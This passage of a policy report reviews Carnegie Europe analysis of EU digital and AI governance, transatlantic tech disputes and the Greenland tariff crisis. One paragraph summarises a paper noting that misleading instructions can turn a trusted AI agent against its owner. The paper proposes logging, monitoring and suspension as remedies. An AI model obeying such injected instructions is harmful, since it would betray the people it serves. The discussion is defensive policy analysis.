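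Richard Youngs disagrees with Csernatoni about what regulation does for democracy. She treats it as a form of democratic oversight, since it lets public authorities hold powerful companies to account. In *Rethinking EU Digital Policies*, Youngs (2025) accepts that tough rules are necessary but thinks they mostly move power from companies to officials, with citizens gaining little say over either. He also warns that a European technology giant might treat its users no better than an American one. This puts him at odds with Csernatoni, who hopes for European AI champions and for EuroStack, a plan to build European alternatives at every level from chips to software. Youngs thinks EuroStack may be desirable but would not in itself give people more influence.

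Youngs proposes "tech citizenship" as a complement to technological sovereignty. The EU would fund experiments in which citizens debate and help decide how governments and companies use technology, and support civic movements that build their own digital tools. He cites Taiwan, where a protest movement led to vTaiwan, a public platform for debating policy. Youngs acknowledges that many European experiments of this kind have disappointed, and that using AI to moderate citizens' assemblies would not change who holds power. His criticism of current policy is more convincing than his remedy. The EU has usually been wary of protest movements, and it is not obvious why its institutions would fund people who might campaign against them. But he asks who decides what being human-centred requires, a question that Balfour's phrase about a human-centred environment leaves out.

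In the most recent paper, *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) examine how the EU governs AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own by using other software. They argue that Europe's problem is "not regulatory volume but regulatory fit". EU law relies heavily on developers and on checks before a product reaches the market, which suits products that behave the same way every time. But an agent's behaviour depends on what it reads and which tools its owner connects to it, so an agent that passes a security test may later be unsafe in another office. An attacker may not need to break in if a misleading instruction can make a trusted agent act against its owner. They say the EU's 2026 Cybersecurity Package still concentrates on older dangers such as insecure components and risky foreign suppliers.

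Csernatoni and Pawlak want the organisations that use AI agents to take on more of the responsibility. The organisations would limit what an agent may do, record its actions, monitor it while it works and be able to suspend it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would lead efforts to share reports of failures. The AI Act's rules on logs and human oversight, now postponed, cover only high-risk uses, which would usually exclude an assistant that reads a company's email.

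Extra duties for hospitals, utilities and town halls that use agents would revive the dispute over cost behind Draghi's call for a pause. Even so, of all the work Carnegie Europe has published on AI under Balfour, this paper comes closest to the last option she put to Bradford, thinking ahead about the rules Europe will need. Balfour has not said whether she would choose that option.

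## Europe's dependence on American and Chinese technology

The foreign companies with the most at stake in Europe's AI rules are American and Chinese, and their governments can retaliate. Balfour has said more about those governments than about the rules. In 2021 she expected Europe and the United States to settle most of their differences over technology through talks. By 2026 she was saying that Europe depended on both the United States and China, and that both were using that dependence against it.

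### The hopes of 2021

In her January 2021 essay on the Biden administration, Balfour wrote that dealing with Washington on technology would take "careful crafting and possible compromises". She saw plenty of room for cooperation, since neither side liked China's use of technology for surveillance. But the EU also wanted technological sovereignty, and it disagreed with Washington about privacy, data and how to tax large technology firms. She advised the EU not to handle each policy separately, because the best compromises might involve several of them.

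Five months later, Balfour (2021), in *The EU-U.S. Summit Is a Test for New Transatlantic Cooperation*, welcomed a plan for an EU-US Trade and Technology Council, which she thought would help with China in particular. Many EU governments were reluctant to accept Biden's description of world politics as a struggle between democracy and authoritarianism, but a council could break the subject into specific problems that they could agree on. It would also give the EU and US a regular place to manage their own disputes. She warned that the opportunity might be brief, and that after 2024 the EU might find itself "left out in the cold".

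The council met six times between September 2021 and April 2024. It helped the two sides coordinate their export controls against Russia and produced a joint roadmap on AI risks, but it did not resolve the disputes over taxes and platform rules. The April 2024 meeting was the last before Trump returned to office, after which technology became a subject of tariff negotiations.

### Dependent on two powers in different ways

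In May 2026, Balfour chaired a public debate that Carnegie released as an episode of Europe Inside Out. Summing up her guests' remarks, she said that Europe relies on the United States for technology, AI and finance, and on China for green technology, industry and exports. Europeans are therefore "asymmetrically dependent on these two major powers", which makes it hard to decide what to deal with first.

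Balfour's guest Anu Bradford said Europe depended on American technology for online platforms, cloud services and payment systems. Noah Barkin, another guest, said Europe had become wholly dependent on China for solar panels and no longer thought that industry worth rebuilding. Europe was still trying to keep its wind turbine industry, while China had the technological lead in batteries and electric cars. European factories also need Chinese rare earths, which Barkin said China had already used for coercion.

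Reducing one of these dependencies can deepen the other. A European data centre built to replace an American cloud provider needs a lot of electricity, and the cheapest solar panels and batteries to supply it come from China. Each power also watches Europe's dealings with the other. According to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026), Washington accused Brussels in August 2026 of enabling China to evade American tariffs. Barkin said Beijing had issued two decrees that in effect threaten retaliation if Europe shifts its supply chains away from China.

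Balfour asked whether Beijing might now court Europe, given Europe's troubles with Washington. Barkin thought not. He said Chinese officials were telling Europeans that Europe had lost its best friend and was the side that had to make concessions. Balfour said China had made some countries dependent on it as a market and others as an investor, which kept them divided. Her impression in Brussels was that they had nevertheless moved closer together over five or six years, at least in how they analysed the problem. (The published transcript prints most of this question under Barkin's name, but he is the one who answers it.) Barkin agreed that there was progress but contrasted France, now among the toughest on China, with Spain, which seeks Chinese investment.

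She also asked how the United States would manage without the European market. Bradford answered that many technology giants earn 20 to 25 percent of their revenue there, and that nobody can produce the most advanced chips without machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Barkin made a similar point about China, which makes roughly a third of the world's manufactured goods but accounts for only about 13 percent of demand, so it has to sell the rest abroad.

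Dependence runs in both directions, but a break would hurt Europe sooner. An American software company can survive a bad quarter in Europe, whereas a hospital that loses its cloud provider is in trouble the same day. Bradford therefore wanted Europe to identify the technologies it cannot do without, such as those for defence, and worry less about losing a service like X. In AI, she would have Europe put less effort into building the largest models and more into using AI well in industry. This is a sensible answer to Balfour's question about priorities, but its drawback is that factories that adopt AI quickly will often adopt American models.

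Balfour wants Europe to engage with both powers on some issues. Earlier in May, as a guest on another podcast episode, Carnegie Europe's *Will Europe Ever Stand Up to Trump?*, she said that the United States was not a partner for Europe at the moment. Yet she listed AI, with nuclear proliferation and climate change, among the possible threats to humanity that nobody can address without Washington and Beijing. She suggested that Europeans start thinking about how to shape talks between the big powers, similar to the arms control talks of the 1970s and 1980s. This is her clearest remark about the dangers of AI itself, and she did not develop it.

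### One negotiation about everything

During the May debate Balfour told Bradford that Europeans had been "caught wrong footed" by the Trump administration's readiness to combine defence, technology rules and trade. Europeans were used to taking trade problems to the World Trade Organization and security problems to NATO. In 2021 Balfour had recommended linking such issues to find compromises with a friendly government, but the Trump administration was now linking them to extract concessions. In November 2025, for example, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told EU ministers in Brussels that they could have a deal on steel and aluminium tariffs if they changed their digital rules. Bradford thought the implied threat to withdraw American security guarantees was more serious than any tariff.

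Balfour suspects that Europe's habit of handling trade and security separately had already hurt it in the July 2025 trade deal, which she considers badly skewed towards the United States. On the Carnegie Europe podcast, she wondered whether the EU's trade and security experts had ever met to work out how strong Europe's position was. Her colleague Stefan Lehne said on the same episode that governments had accepted the deal partly because they feared a trade war would end American help for Ukraine. Balfour replied that European military support had begun to exceed American support in January 2024. Her comparison weakens the case for giving way, but money is an imperfect measure because Ukraine also relied on American intelligence and air defence missiles that Europe could not quickly replace.

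Bradford proposed an economic security council in which the people responsible for trade, defence and technology would make decisions together. She credited the idea to the Dutch political theorist Luuk van Middelaar. Such a council could at least anticipate threats that span these areas. It would still have to persuade national governments to accept its trade-offs, and Balfour's 2024 chapter explains why they might refuse.

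### The American campaign against the digital rulebook

In February 2025, Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and fines. That April the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, and in December it fined X €120 million in its first penalty under the Digital Services Act. Later that month the US State Department barred five people from entering the country: Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and four campaigners against online abuse and disinformation.

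American pressure on the EU grew in 2026. In June Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on EU countries that planned new taxes on digital services (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). On 21 July, 25 members of Congress asked him to open trade investigations into Europe's technology rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for steering users of its search engine and app store towards its own services. The next day Trump announced an investigation and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

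The administration makes two complaints. The first is about censorship through the Brussels effect. The Digital Services Act requires American platforms to moderate content by European standards, and if they apply one policy everywhere, Americans lose speech that their constitution protects. The second is that Europe writes its competition rules and sets its fines to hold back American firms that it cannot compete with.

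The EU replies that it has a sovereign right to regulate its own market and that its laws apply to any company of a certain size, whatever its nationality. It adds that other European and national laws, not the Digital Services Act, define illegal speech.

The fine against X is weak evidence for the American claim of censorship. It concerned misleading "verified" badges, a poor archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data, all of which X can fix without deleting any opinions. The critics have a stronger case against platforms' duty to reduce "systemic risks", including harm to public debate, because it gives officials some influence over how platforms treat lawful posts.

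The charge that the EU unfairly targets American companies is harder to settle. By mid-2024 the Commission had named seven gatekeepers, five of them American technology giants. The other two were ByteDance, which is Chinese, and Booking, an Amsterdam company with an American parent. Europe has so few giants of its own that a neutral size limit will produce a list like this, but Washington's suspicion is understandable. Trump's claim that Apple had received $15 billion in EU fines does not help his argument, since Ingham (2026) notes in *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine* that it is unclear where his numbers come from. The sum may include the €13 billion in back taxes that Apple had to pay Ireland, which were not a fine.

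Washington also has supporters inside the EU. Jackson (2026), in *Charting the Transatlantic Far Right Campaign Against Europe's Digital Rules*, searched for parliamentary questions, letters and speeches that echo the censorship argument and found nine documents, backed by 55 members of the European Parliament, less than 8 percent of the chamber and mostly from the far right. Jackson considers repeal of the Digital Services Act unlikely and weaker enforcement much more likely, because it could attract the centre-right. Germany's digital minister, the Christian Democrat Karsten Wildberger, said in October 2025 that the pendulum had swung "way too far" on digital regulation. Balfour has studied these far-right parties too, but *The European Radical Right in the Age of Trump 2.0* (Balfour, Lehne and Ventura, 2025) covers elections, trade and security, not the dispute over technology rules.

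### The Greenland crisis

Balfour's best example of Europe standing up to Washington comes from the dispute over Greenland rather than from technology. On 17 January 2026, Trump announced a 10 percent tariff on goods from Denmark and seven other European countries that had sent soldiers to Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom. The tariff would begin on 1 February, rise to 25 percent in June and stay until the United States had a deal to buy the island.

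The EU had two possible responses. The first was a set of tariffs, covering €93 billion worth of American goods a year, that it had approved during the 2025 trade dispute and then suspended. The suspension was due to expire in early February, so the EU could retaliate by letting it lapse.

The second was the Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a decision. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case. The member states then have about two months to decide whether the foreign government's actions amount to coercion, and no single country can veto the finding. If talks with that government fail, the EU can impose tariffs, shut companies out of public contracts, restrict investment and services, or suspend intellectual property rights.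 French President Emmanuel Macron called for its use. These stages meant it could not have taken effect before the American tariffs did, but it could be used against banks and technology companies, which a tariff on goods would not affect.

The EU used neither. On 21 January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Trump ruled out taking Greenland by force, and a few hours later he withdrew the tariffs.

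Balfour wrote about the episode three days later in *The Guardian*. According to the headline, the EU had at last threatened Trump with economic measures, but the markets made him retreat. She repeated the explanation on the Carnegie Europe podcast in May, saying that the EU raised the idea of the Anti-Coercion Instrument, the markets noticed, and Trump backed down. Trump himself said he had agreed "the framework of a future deal" on Greenland and the Arctic with Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, and so no longer needed the tariffs.

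The timing supports Balfour's view. American markets had their first chance to react on the Tuesday, after a Monday holiday, and the S&P 500 share index fell by about 2 percent. Government bonds fell too. Trump complained about the drop in his speech the next day. He had also paused his worldwide tariffs in April 2025 after a slump in the bond market. The framework, by contrast, did not give him the purchase he had set as his condition, and a 1951 treaty already allowed the United States to keep bases on the island.

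However, the talks that followed did produce an agreement. Balfour's colleague Marc Pierini writes in *The Denmark-Greenland-U.S. Agreement Needs to Stand the Test of Time* that the agreement will help Washington dominate Greenland politically and economically, although it acknowledges Danish and Greenlandic sovereignty. Trump may have dropped his tariff threat because of the markets and still gained something from making it.

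How much the EU contributed is also uncertain. In Balfour's account, investors were reacting to the prospect of European retaliation. They could equally have feared Trump's tariffs or the breakup of NATO, in which case shares would have fallen even if the EU had said nothing. Balfour calls the EU's trade weapons "untested territory", and in May she did not think the danger to Greenland was over.

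### Would it work for AI rules?

If Washington threatened tariffs to make the EU drop part of the AI Act, the Anti-Coercion Instrument would fit the case well, because the threat would be clear and aimed at a particular law. But a market panic would be less likely than in January. The US Supreme Court has since struck down Trump's largest tariffs, and the administration now relies on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which Superville and Binkley describe as allowing tariffs against "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" practices. Section 301 requires an investigation first, so investors would have months to adjust to the prospect of tariffs. Some of them would also welcome looser EU rules for companies whose shares they own.

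The EU could threaten American technology companies directly. A few of them make up around a third of the value of the S&P 500, so a credible plan to restrict their European business would quickly hurt American savers. But such a plan would be hard to make credible, because Europe depends on these companies. Lehne says 90 percent of European data is on American servers and calls Europe "an American colony" in technology. A ban on American cloud services would hurt European offices first. Narrower measures, such as excluding a company from public contracts or suspending some of its intellectual property rights, would be easier to carry out and more credible.

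Europeans would also be less united over AI rules than they were over Greenland. Hardly anyone in the EU wanted Denmark to sell Greenland, but many governments and companies want lighter rules for AI, and the argument over a pause began within the EU. Washington might not need to make an open threat if officials quietly enforced the rules less strictly, and the Anti-Coercion Instrument does not protect against that.

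Balfour says the EU is much more powerful in trade than in technology, where it lacks innovation and competitive companies. She blames this weakness mostly on national governments that have not acted on advice they already have. She also worries about a "cognitive dependence" on the United States that would outlast material dependence.

A tax on digital services may test Europe's autonomy sooner than the AI Act does. On 25 November 2026 Washington proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners, including the EU (Euronews, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included*, 2026). The American trade office cited excess industrial capacity, not digital rules, as the official grounds (USTR, 2026). Two days later Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), summarising a Politico report, described European leaders as open to a fight with Trump over a digital tax, defence purchases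 and money for Ukraine.
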